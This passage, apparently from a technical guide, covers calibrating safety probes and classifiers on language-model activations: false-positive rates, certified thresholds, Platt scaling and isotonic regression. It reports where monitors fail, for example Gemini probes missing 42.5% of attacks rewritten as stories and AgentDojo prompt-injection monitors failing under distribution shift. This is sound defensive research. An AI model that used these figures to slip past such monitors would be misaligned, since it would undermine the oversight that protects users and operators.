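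The positives of other concepts are a third source of negatives for a detector bank. Texts about medicine can serve as negatives for Taxation, and the FPR on them measures how often medical texts set off the Taxation detector. Goldberg and colleagues show a similar error in a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The dog's region scored fairly high for Person, although nobody was in the picture. The operator already has these texts, so the test takes little extra work.

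The effect of such confusion depends on the other concept's base rate. If the Taxation detector fires on 3% of medical texts, and these make up a fifth of the stream, they alone add about 0.6 percentage points to its overall FPR. Threats are so rare that they can't add more than 0.1 points, even if the detector fires on every one. The operator also has to check the labels, because a question about deducting medical bills is a positive for both Medicine and Taxation.

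### The data behind the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used several kinds of negatives and positives, and kept a separate error rate for each. The table shows where each kind appeared and how their selected probe performed on the test data.

| Prompts | Probe training | Choosing the threshold | Testing | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fired on 0.7% |
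| Near misses, short | Yes | No | Yes | Fired on 6.7% |
| Near misses, several turns | Yes | No | Yes | Fired on 11.5% |
| Ordinary, long | No | No | Yes | Fired on 1.2% |
| Attacks, short | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed 8.6% |
| Attacks, several turns | Yes | No | Yes | Missed 26.3% |
| Attacks, long | No | No | Yes | Missed 3.0% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | Missed 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes | Missed 42.5% |

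(An appendix also lists validation counts for long prompts, which conflicts with the split shown here.)

The short near misses were harmless security questions chosen by experts, such as requests to explain a past data breach or check code for weaknesses. The probe fired on them almost ten times as often as on short ordinary prompts, so one pooled FPR would mostly reflect how many of each kind the test set contained. Kramár and colleagues instead combined the separate rates with weights. They counted a false alarm on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as one on near misses because they considered occasional mistakes on near misses acceptable.

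The positive texts need the same variety. Short attacks alone would give a recall estimate of about 91%, but the probe caught fewer than 60% of attacks rewritten as stories.

The ordinary prompts used for training also came from a different Google product than those used for threshold selection and testing. The ordinary prompts used to choose the threshold were unrelated to coding, while the short ones used for testing were all about coding. The 0.7% is therefore evidence that the threshold transfers to a somewhat different stream. An operator who mainly wants an accurate FPR for a known stream should draw the calibration negatives from that stream, and can reserve other sources for testing how well the threshold transfers.

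### Positives hidden among the negatives

Ordinary traffic contains positives. If the operator treats all of it as negative, the highest scores in the calibration set partly belong to real positives, and the threshold ends up too high. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of hidden positives. A threshold that flags a share $\alpha$ of the whole set then satisfies

$$\alpha = \varepsilon r + (1-\varepsilon) f$$

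where $r$ is recall and $f$ the true FPR. The hidden positives use up part of the false-alarm budget. The next table shows the result in the running example if the operator takes the unlabelled stream and sets thresholds that flag 1% of it.

| Concept | Hidden positives | Correct threshold | Threshold from unlabelled stream | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 20% | 2.33 | 4.64 | almost 0 | 5% instead of 75% |
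| Taxation | 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.4% | 63% instead of 75% |
| Threat | 0.1% | 4.49 | 4.53 | 0.9% | 74% instead of 75% |

Setting the threshold on unlabelled traffic causes little error when positives are much rarer than the target FPR, but severe error when they are more common. Unlabelled traffic is therefore good enough for the Threat probe at a 1% target, but it wouldn't be at 0.1%.

The documentation of *LLM Concept Probe Dashboard* (2025), an unreviewed software project, describes a procedure with this risk. For each concept, the software averages the standardised scores of 100 random WildChat conversations and subtracts that average from all later scores. The largest correction listed, 2.8 standard deviations, was for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and the developers attribute it to adversarial prompts in WildChat. Subtracting 2.8 has the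 same effect as raising the threshold by 2.8. The procedure has no labelling step, so nobody knows how much of the correction comes from real jailbreak attempts.

Fixing this doesn't require labelling every text, because the threshold depends on the highest scores. In a sample of 10,000 texts from the running example's stream, about 175 score above Taxation's correct threshold of 2.33, and 75 of those are about tax. A reviewer can work down from the highest score, removing positives, until the negatives found so far make up 1% of all negatives. The 25 or so tax texts further down hardly matter, because they only make the count of negatives slightly too large. The reviewer should work from a written definition of the concept and without seeing the scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to relabel awkward false alarms as positives, which would make the threshold too low.

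For detectors that score tokens, the harmless words in a positive text are also unreliable as negatives. Attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information between tokens, can spread a concept to nearby tokens. Goldberg and colleagues therefore took negative tokens only from samples without the concept.

### Duplicates, templates and splitting by source

A calibration set can contain thousands of texts and still hold little information. If 500 negatives are copies of one form letter, the detector fires on all of them or none, and the FPR can jump by a large amount at a single score. Texts generated from one template behave similarly, though less strictly. Suppose that each template produces $m$ texts, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between two texts from the same template in whether they exceed the threshold. The standard formula for the effective sample size is

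$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

A sample of 1,000 texts, with 20 per template and a correlation of 0.5 between texts from the same template, is worth about 95 independent texts. The operator should therefore count independent sources rather than rows. The next section covers how many independent texts a given FPR requires.

Gao's test data for web-browsing agents had 2,237 rows, recorded before each browser action, but only 28 independent task templates with negatives. The calibration set had 23 such templates, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% false positive rate, so Gao did not set one.

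Texts with a common origin also cause leaks between splits. If one version of a prompt is in the training data and another is in the calibration set, the probe has in effect been trained on the calibration text. Its scores on that text may be unusually good, and a threshold based on them may be too low for new texts. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this. Kramár and colleagues built their long attacks by adding code to short ones, and 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks matched the core of a short prompt in the training data. They excluded these, which left 436.

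The operator should group texts by whatever they share, such as the original prompt, conversation, author or template, and assign each whole group to training, calibration or testing. Rewritten versions should go in the same group as their originals. The operator should assign the groups before training the probe, and choose the layer and pooling method without looking at the calibration or test groups.

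Leaks between training and test data don't always change the result much. In a published dataset for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the training data. On the other 762, recall was 70.7% at the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71.9% on the full test set.

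## Setting each threshold for a fixed false-positive rate

Once an operator has independent negatives for a concept, setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate (FPR) takes little more than sorting their scores. But the threshold depends on which negatives are in the sample, so under the simplest rule the true FPR exceeds the target about half the time. A stricter rule keeps the true FPR below the target with 95% confidence but lowers recall somewhat.

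### Taking the quantile

For one concept, with $n$ negatives and a target FPR of $\alpha$, the operator does the following:

1. Compute one score per alarm unit for every negative, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply $n$ by $\alpha$ and round down. This is how many negatives may score above the threshold.
3. Take the next score on the list as the threshold.
4. Fire only on scores strictly above it.
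5. Measure recall on positives that played no part in training the probe.

With 1,000 negatives and a 1% target, ten negatives may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the 11th largest score. In the running example, this threshold is typically about 2.3 for Medicine and Taxation and about 4.4 for Threat. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works on any scale and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

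When a test set has few negatives, the possible FPRs are far apart. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening tool for biological sequences, used 362 negatives. An FPR of exactly 1% is impossible with that number, because three false alarms give 0.83% and four give 1.10%. The paper reports the nearer value, 1.10%, with a recall of 72.0%. Rounding down, as in step 2, gives an FPR of 0.83% and a recall of 71.0%.

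Step 4 matters when scores tie. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 negatives share the highest score, so the 11th largest score is also that value. A detector that fires on scores at or above the threshold has an FPR of 4% on the sample, while one that fires only above it has an FPR of zero. The strict version may lose recall, but it never exceeds the target on the sample. Apart from duplicated texts, rounding is a common cause of ties. An overconfident probe may return values so close to 1 that the computer stores them all as 1.0, and then no text can score above the threshold. Setting the threshold on the log-odds, before applying the logistic function, usually avoids this.

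### How far the true rate can be from the target

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the plain rule on simulated scores in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points negative, and set a threshold on each dataset for an FPR of 5%. They knew the true distributions, so they could compute each threshold's true FPR. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

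Results on real data vary in the same way. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calibrated a watermark detector on 20 random splits of the data, with a target FPR of 5%. The FPR on held-out data averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%.

The size of this variation follows from a short argument. Let $q(t)$ be the true FPR at threshold $t$, meaning the share of all possible negatives that score above $t$. A random negative is in the top 1% of negatives 1% of the time, in the top 2% of them 2% of the time, and so on. If scores never tie, $q$ evaluated at a random negative's score is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The $r$-th largest of $n$ scores, $T_r$, has the $r$-th smallest of these values, and the $r$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers follows a Beta distribution:

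$$q(T_r) \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; n-r+1), \qquad \text{mean } \frac{r}{n+1}$$

When the threshold is the 11th largest of 1,000 scores, the true FPR averages 1.1% and lies between about 0.6% and 1.7% in nine samples out of ten. On the 99,000 Taxation negatives of the running example, that range is about 610 to 1,670 false alarms.

### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

The true FPR at $T_r$ exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $r$ of the $n$ sampled negatives come from the top $\alpha$ of all negatives. The number that do is binomial, so

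$$\Pr\big(q(T_r) > \alpha\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The operator chooses the largest $r$ for which this probability is at most 5%. This is the same as requiring the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution to be at most $\alpha$. The table shows four choices for 1,000 negatives and a 1% target. Recall is for Taxation at each row's average FPR.

| Threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% | Recall |
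|---|---|---|---|
| 11th largest (plain rule) | 1.10% | 58% | 76% |
| 10th largest | 1.00% | 46% | 75% |
| 6th largest | 0.60% | 6.6% | 69% |
| 5th largest (95% confidence) | 0.50% | 2.9% | 66% |

Using the 6th largest score as the threshold would just exceed the 5% limit, so the certified threshold is the 5th largest. Its recall is about ten points lower than the plain rule's, but more negatives narrow that gap. With 10,000 negatives, the certified threshold is the 84th largest score, with an average FPR of 0.84% and recall of 73%.

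Tied scores make the certified rule more cautious, but it remains valid as long as the detector fires only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Gao originally recorded a rule that also fired at the threshold, and corrected it before publication. No test score equaled a threshold, so the correction changed no decisions.

The rule comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while keeping the other within a limit, whereas ordinary classifiers minimise the overall error rate. Here that means the highest recall for an FPR of at most $\alpha$. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) replaced the plain quantile with a higher-ranked score to guarantee the limit with high probability. Tong and colleagues later gave the binomial calculation above, which works for any classifier that returns a score, including logistic regression.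 In their simulation, the resulting threshold kept the true FPR below 5% at least 95% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends the approach to classifiers that may decline to decide.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration negatives are independent of each other and of the probe's training data, and future negatives come from the same distribution. It also covers one detector at a time, so 95% confidence in all the detectors together requires a stricter setting for each.

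Conformal prediction, a family of methods that also use ranks, gives a weaker guarantee. *SwarmReconGuard* uses it with 299 harmless streams and a 1% target. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = 297$, the third largest. The FPR then averages at most 1% over repeated calibrations, but any single calibration can have up to a 42% chance of giving a true FPR above 1%. The average guarantee may suit an operator who recalibrates often, but one who will use the same threshold for months has more reason to want the certified version.

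### The smallest number of negatives that works

The highest threshold the rule can choose is the largest negative score. Its true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ negatives comes from the top $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Setting this to at most $\delta$, the accepted chance of failure, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is roughly $3/\alpha$. The last two columns compare the Taxation detector's recall at the average FPR of the minimum sample with its recall at exactly the target FPR.

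| Target FPR | Minimum negatives | Average FPR at the minimum | Recall at the minimum | Recall at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% | 81% | 91% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% | 61% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% | 34% | 46% |

(Tong and colleagues give 45 as the minimum for a 10% target with 95% confidence, but their own formula gives 29. The 45 belongs to a 5% target with 90% confidence.)

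More negatives than the minimum are useful, because the minimum puts the threshold at the largest negative score, which is usually much stricter than necessary. The counts also refer to independent negatives. The earlier sample of 1,000 texts from 50 templates is equivalent to about 95 independent texts, which would be roughly enough for a 5% target but not for 1%.

If there are too few negatives, the operator should not set a threshold for the detector at that target. The alternatives are to collect more negatives, accept a higher FPR or accept less confidence. The plain rule returns a threshold even when there are too few negatives. *A Calibration-Referenced Protocol for Measuring Decision Stability under Reference Bank Compression* (Chen and Yu, 2026) studied detectors of defects in factory images and set thresholds from 32 images at a time. For a nominal 1% target, the plain rule chose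 the highest of the 32 scores. If all 32 images are normal, the true FPR of such a threshold averages $1/33$, or about 3%. Chen and Yu measured the FPR separately on labelled images instead of assuming it matched the nominal rate, and redrew the calibration images 200 times to see how many decisions changed.

*The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) set the threshold for each of its watermark detectors at the 99th percentile of scores on 250 clean outputs, also fewer than the 299 needed for 1%. Across 147 test conditions, the median FPR was 0.4% and the maximum was 4.0%, with 103 conditions at or below 1%. Each FPR was measured on 250 held-out images, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.4%.

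### Measuring recall

The threshold depends only on the negatives in the calibration set, so the positives can still give a fair estimate of recall. That estimate will tend to be too high if the operator has used those positives to choose between probes or layers.

Measured recall is often very uncertain. If a detector catches 15 of 20 positives, its measured recall is 75%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If it catches 150 of 200, the interval runs from about 68% to 81%. Random samples contain few positives for rare concepts, so operators usually collect positives in some other way. The measured recall then applies to the kind of positives they collected.

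A high AUROC doesn't much narrow the confidence interval for recall at a low FPR. On a balanced subset of 200 sequences, the tool described in *BioFirewall* had an AUROC of 0.992. Its recall at a 1% FPR was 63%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 98%. That FPR allowed only one negative above the threshold, so a few extreme sequences could change the measured recall substantially.

The certified rule also works with the two classes swapped. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 95% of positives, an operator needs at least 59 independent positives. With exactly 59, the threshold must be just below their lowest score. Tong and colleagues used this version on historical data about mass killings, where missing a case is the worse error and only 60 of 6,365 records were cases. The swapped rule controls recall but doesn't limit the FPR, so it suits a first-stage detector that passes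 its alarms to a more accurate one.

### Certified thresholds on four benchmarks

Gao's study is the most direct test of certified thresholds on activation monitors. It covers four prediction problems and uses 95% confidence throughout:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Calibration negatives | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | Input | 69 | Largest | 3rd largest |
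| LASR | Whether a Llama model will refuse | Request | 372 | 12th largest | 28th largest |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | Case of ten attempts | 100 | 2nd largest | 5th largest |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | Task template | 23 | None | None |

In each setting, Gao compared three monitors. The first used only visible information, such as word frequencies and, in the last three settings, forecasts from a larger language model. The second was an activation probe, and the third combined the two. Gao fixed the layers, features and thresholds before using the test data, and required a recall of at least 80% at both targets. Gao planned the analyses of AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench in advance. For the other two, Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks.

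The next table gives the test results. "AgentDojo, mean" is a secondary probe that averages activations over the whole request, while the main AgentDojo probe uses those at the last token.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | FPR / recall, 5% target | FPR / recall, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Visible | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
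| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR | Visible | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Visible | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Probe | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, mean | Probe | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
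| ST-WebAgentBench | Visible | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Combined | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor reached 80% recall at either target. In the first setting, this is probably partly because the calibration set was small. With 69 negatives, the 5% threshold had to be the largest score, and the FPR on test data was 1% or less. A larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall.

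Gao also tried the plain rule on LASR, which had more negatives. At a 10% target, it raised the probe's recall from 77.8% to 81.3%, which would have passed, but the FPR on test data was 11.4%. At 5%, recall was only 74.8% with the plain rule. So the probe may have narrowly failed at 10% because the certified rule is conservative, but at 5% the scores of positives and negatives overlap too much for any rule to make it pass.

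The AgentDojo results are worse. The secondary probe has an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting and only four at the 10% setting. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold is based on the highest score in each case. With only 38 positives, the true recall at the 5% setting could be as high as about 9%, but that would not make the probe much more useful.

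The main AgentDojo probe failed in a different way. At the 10% setting it fired on 14 of 75 negative cases, or 18.7%, although the 95% upper bound from calibration was 8.9%. Gao calculated that if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, chance alone would produce at least 14 false alarms only 0.17% of the time, allowing for the uncertainty in the threshold. More likely, the test cases differed from the calibration cases, which involved different user tasks. No rule based on calibration scores alone can protect against such a difference. Text detectors can show similar overshoots. In *NormDetect* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times its calibration rate.

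With the 23 negative templates in ST-WebAgentBench, the lowest FPR that Gao could certify is 12.2%, since $0.878^{23}$ is about 0.05. Gao therefore set the thresholds to infinity. The monitors raised no alarms, but Gao doesn't count this as an FPR of zero, because the monitors were effectively switched off.

The definition of the alarm unit also had a large effect. Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results ten times, each time using only one of the ten attempts at each case. Only four of the ten versions had enough negatives to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. All ten had enough for a 10% rate, but the combined monitor's recall ranged from 0% to 96%. Some of that range is noise because each version had so few positives.

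The study still gives some support to probes. At the 5% setting, adding activations to visible features raised recall by 26 points in Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points in LASR (8 to 14), but did not raise it in AgentDojo. The 80% requirement was Gao's own. The study also used four chosen benchmarks, and its two planned tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so the results can't show how often probes fail in practice.

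### How developers set thresholds in practice

Few developers use certified thresholds. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated linear probes and text classifiers to the same refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes defences for Anthropic's Claude models. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used linear probes to detect planted errors in arithmetic problems.

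| Work | Type of detector | Threshold rule | Calibration texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probes and text classifiers | 0.1% refused | WildChat conversations |
| Goel and colleagues | Probes | 99th percentile, among other rules | Problems without planted errors |
| *IdeaLens* | Text detector | 99th percentile, at least 25 expected false positives | 80,000 human-written documents |
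| Gao | Probes, visible features, and both | Certified with 95% confidence | 23 to 372 independent negatives |

A target of 0.1% is strict, and certifying it would take at least 2,995 independent negatives. Cunningham and colleagues counted every refusal on WildChat as a false positive, including correct ones, so the true FPR there can't be above about 0.1%. On production traffic, three systems built from text classifiers calibrated in this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of requests. Their final system starts with a linear probe and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

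Setting each detector's threshold to give the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations made it possible to compare detectors with very different scores. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the best probe let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as few as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier, so equal refusal rates on ordinary conversations don't ensure equal rates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

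Goel and colleagues computed their 99th percentile from out-of-fold scores. They divided the data into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe scored a text it had been trained on. This uses every text for both training and calibration, which helps when labels are scarce. However, they then trained a final probe on all the data, and its scores may be on a slightly different scale from the scores used to set the threshold, so the order-statistic guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Their dataset has 500 clean problems. With that many independent negatives, a certified 1% threshold would be the 2nd largest score, while the plain 99th-percentile rule uses the 6th largest.

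By default, Goel and colleagues instead used the Youden threshold, which maximises recall minus FPR. In the running example it would be 1.5 for Taxation, halfway between the two means, with a recall of 93% and an FPR of 6.7%. It gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of FPR, but Taxation has 99 negatives for every positive, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. Goel and colleagues' probes separated the classes so well that the two thresholds were nearly the same, but the difference would be large for a weaker probe.

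The rule in *IdeaLens* limits how uncertain the plain quantile can be. With 25 expected false positives above the threshold, the true FPR lies between about 0.7 and 1.4 times the target in nine samples out of ten. The rule prevents thresholds based on one or two extreme texts, but it doesn't ensure that the FPR is below the target. With 10,000 documents and a target of 0.25%, which just meets the requirement of 25 expected false positives, the plain threshold would be the 26th largest score and a certified threshold would be the 17th. Even with 80,000 calibration documents, the detector's FPR depended on the source of the text. With the 1% threshold, it flagged no more than 0.05% of about 10,000 ordinary web pages but 4.8% of the human texts in one benchmark.

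Kramár and colleagues let their weights for false alarms and misses determine the FPR of their Gemini probes, rather than fixing it directly. Their cascade used two thresholds: the probe dismisses a prompt that scores at or below the lower one and fires at or above the upper one, and a language model classifies the cases in between. When the language model classified 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. An operator who wants guarantees could instead certify each threshold separately, using negatives to set the upper one for a fixed FPR and positives to set the lower one for a fixed recall.

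## Turning scores into probabilities with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A threshold with a certified FPR determines when a detector fires, but not how likely each alarm is to be correct. A reviewer who has time for only some of the alarms from 23 detectors would want to start with those most likely to be correct, but raw scores from different detectors aren't comparable. Platt scaling and isotonic regression turn each detector's scores into probabilities that can be compared.

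In the worked examples below, half of the calibration texts are positives unless stated otherwise. Adjusting the resulting probabilities to the real base rate is a separate step.

### Fitting the sigmoid

Platt (1999) developed his method for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. He trained the classifier as usual and then fitted a sigmoid to its outputs. For a detector with score $s$, the fitted probability is

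$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}, \qquad \log\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)} = a s + b$$

The slope $a$ determines how fast the probability rises with the score, and the probability is 0.5 at $s = -b/a$. (Platt's own formula has the opposite signs for $a$ and $b$.)

The operator chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the log-loss over the calibration texts:

$$L(a, b) = -\sum_i \big[\, t_i \log p_i + (1 - t_i) \log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

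Here $p_i$ is the fitted probability for text $i$ and $t_i$ is its target, which would normally be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. With those targets, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for either label. For a negative, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of exactly 1 gives an infinite loss.

Platt used slightly softer targets. With $N_+$ positives and $N_-$ negatives, they are

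$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

With targets of 0 and 1, the fit has no finite solution if every positive in the calibration set scores above every negative, just as in probe training. Softer targets prevent this because the loss rises once the curve is steep enough to overshoot them. The target for positives is 0.917 with 10 positives and 0.999 with 1,000, so softening matters most for concepts with few labelled positives.

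In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng prove that this loss is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. They also found faults in Platt's published pseudo-code. On 110 fitting problems from one dataset, it caused an average of 589 overflow errors and sometimes returned a poor fit. One cause was computing $1 - p$ when $p$ is so close to 1 that most of the digits are lost. They rewrote the loss to avoid that subtraction, and the LIBSVM library has used their version since version 2.6. An operator is better off using a maintained library than coding the formula directly.

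Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\sum p_i = \sum t_i$. The average fitted probability on the calibration set therefore equals the average target, which is almost exactly the share of positives. The scikit-learn guide *Probability calibration* calls this the balance property of logistic regression. It is a quick check that the fit has worked, and it also means that $b$ depends on the mix of positives and negatives in the calibration set.

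### The curves for Medicine, Taxation and Threat

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, show that the sigmoid is exactly right if the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. Let the means be $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. With balanced data, the odds of a positive equal the likelihood ratio of the score, so

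$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{(s-\mu_-)^2 - (s-\mu_+)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma^2}\left(s - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}\right)$$

The terms in $s^2$ cancel because both curves have the same $\sigma$, so the log-odds are a straight line in $s$. For Medicine and Taxation, the means are 3 and 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, so the log-odds are $3(s - 1.5) = 3s - 4.5$. For Threat, the means are 5.5 and 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 2.25, so the log-odds are $2(s - 3.25) = 2s - 6.5$.

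A score of 3 therefore means a probability of 99% for Taxation but 38% for Threat. At the threshold that gives a 1% FPR (2.33 or 4.49, depending on the detector), all three detectors have log-odds of 2.48, or a probability of 92%. A shared cut-off of 0.92 on the fitted probabilities would give each detector an FPR of 1%.

That works only because the three detectors separate positives from negatives equally well. For the weaker Taxation detector, whose positives follow Normal(1, 1), the log-odds are $s - 0.5$. A cut-off of 0.92 corresponds to a score of about 3, where the FPR is 0.14% and recall is 2%. Calibrated probabilities have the same meaning for every concept, but the same probability cut-off can give different FPRs for different concepts.

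Kull and colleagues point out that the sigmoid is right whenever the ratio of the two score distributions behaves as it would for bell curves of equal width, even if the distributions aren't bell curves. It is wrong if, for example, the scores of positives vary more than those of negatives. If Taxation's positives had a standard deviation of 2, the log-odds would be about $0.375s^2 + 0.75s - 1.82$. A straight line fitted to this curve tends to be too high in the middle and too low at high scores. Real detectors may have this problem, since Goldberg and colleagues found a long upper tail in the token scores of positives.

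Platt scaling also has some theoretical support for use on probes, which are often linear classifiers with thousands of inputs. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) identifies conditions under which Platt scaling makes such classifiers well calibrated as the held-out calibration set grows. The result is about large calibration sets, so an operator can't use it to predict how accurate a fit to 100 texts will be.

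### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Kull and colleagues credit its use for calibrating classifiers to Zadrozny and Elkan (2002). Among all functions that never fall, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the labels. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it as follows:

1. Sort the calibration texts by score and give each positive the value 1 and each negative the value 0.
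2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, pool the two texts into a block and give both the average of their labels.
3. Treat each block as one unit and keep pooling, including with earlier blocks, until no value is lower than the one before it.

The next table shows this applied to eight texts scored by the Taxation detector, four positive and four negative. The scores of the two groups overlap more than usual so that the example includes pooling.

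| Score | −0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 1.0 and 1.2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 1.4 and 1.7 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 2.2 to the block of 1.4 and 1.7 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool the blocks of 1/2 and 1/3 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1 |

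Adding the text at 2.2 lowers its block's value to 1/3, which is less than the previous block's 1/2, so the algorithm pools the two blocks. The combined block has two positives among five texts, so its value is 2/5.

The finished function returns 0 at −0.3, 0.4 for every score from 1.0 to 2.2, and 1 from 2.9 upwards. For scores between these blocks, the scikit-learn implementation that Kull and colleagues used interpolates linearly, so a score of 2.55 gets 0.7.

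The true log-odds are $3s - 4.5$, so the true probability is 18% at a score of 1.0 and 89% at 2.2, but the fitted value is 40% at both. Eight texts are far too few, but larger samples also produce flat blocks.

Isotonic fits also produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The fit gives the lowest scores a probability of 0 if the lowest-scoring calibration text is a negative, and the highest scores a probability of 1 if the highest-scoring text is a positive. For any useful detector, both conditions nearly always hold. With 1,000 negatives for Taxation, the highest-scoring negative usually scores about 3.2, and texts above it get a probability of 1. The true probability at 3.3 is 99.5%. This difference matters after correction for Taxation's 1% base rate, because the 99.5% becomes 69% while a probability of 1 stays at 1. An operator can limit the outputs to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, although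 the choice of limits is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why Platt scaling can't improve recall at a fixed FPR

The ROC curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to the raw scores leaves the curve unchanged. For any raw score $s$ and threshold $t$, $g(s) > g(t)$ exactly when $s > t$. A detector that fires when $g(s) > g(t)$ therefore fires on the same texts as one that fires when $s > t$, so it has the same recall and FPR.

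For Platt scaling with a positive slope, every cut-off $u$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to a raw threshold, $t = (\log\frac{u}{1-u} - b)/a$, so the raw scores and the probabilities give the same pairs of FPR and recall. At a 1% FPR, the Taxation detector catches 75% of positives both before and after Platt scaling, and raising that recall at the same FPR would require a better detector. If the fitted slope is negative, the ranking reverses, and the operator should check whether the labels are swapped or the detector doesn't work on these texts.

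Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing. It gives all texts in a block the same value, so no threshold can separate them. In the example with eight texts, suppose the operator will accept an FPR of 50%. On the raw scores, a threshold between 1.2 and 1.4 meets this target with a recall of 75%. On the isotonic values, the detector can fire on the top two texts, with an FPR of 0% and a recall of 50%, or on the top seven, with an FPR of 75%. No threshold gives a result in between, so the operator has to use the first option and loses 25 points of recall.

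AUROC on these eight texts nonetheless rises from 11/16 (0.69) to 13/16 (0.81), because ties count as half. According to Kull and colleagues, the blocks are the segments of the ROC curve's convex hull, the outline left after filling in the curve's dents, so AUROC on the calibration texts can't fall. It may well fall on new texts, and *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) warns that calibrating a classifier's outputs after training can make it worse at telling the classes apart.

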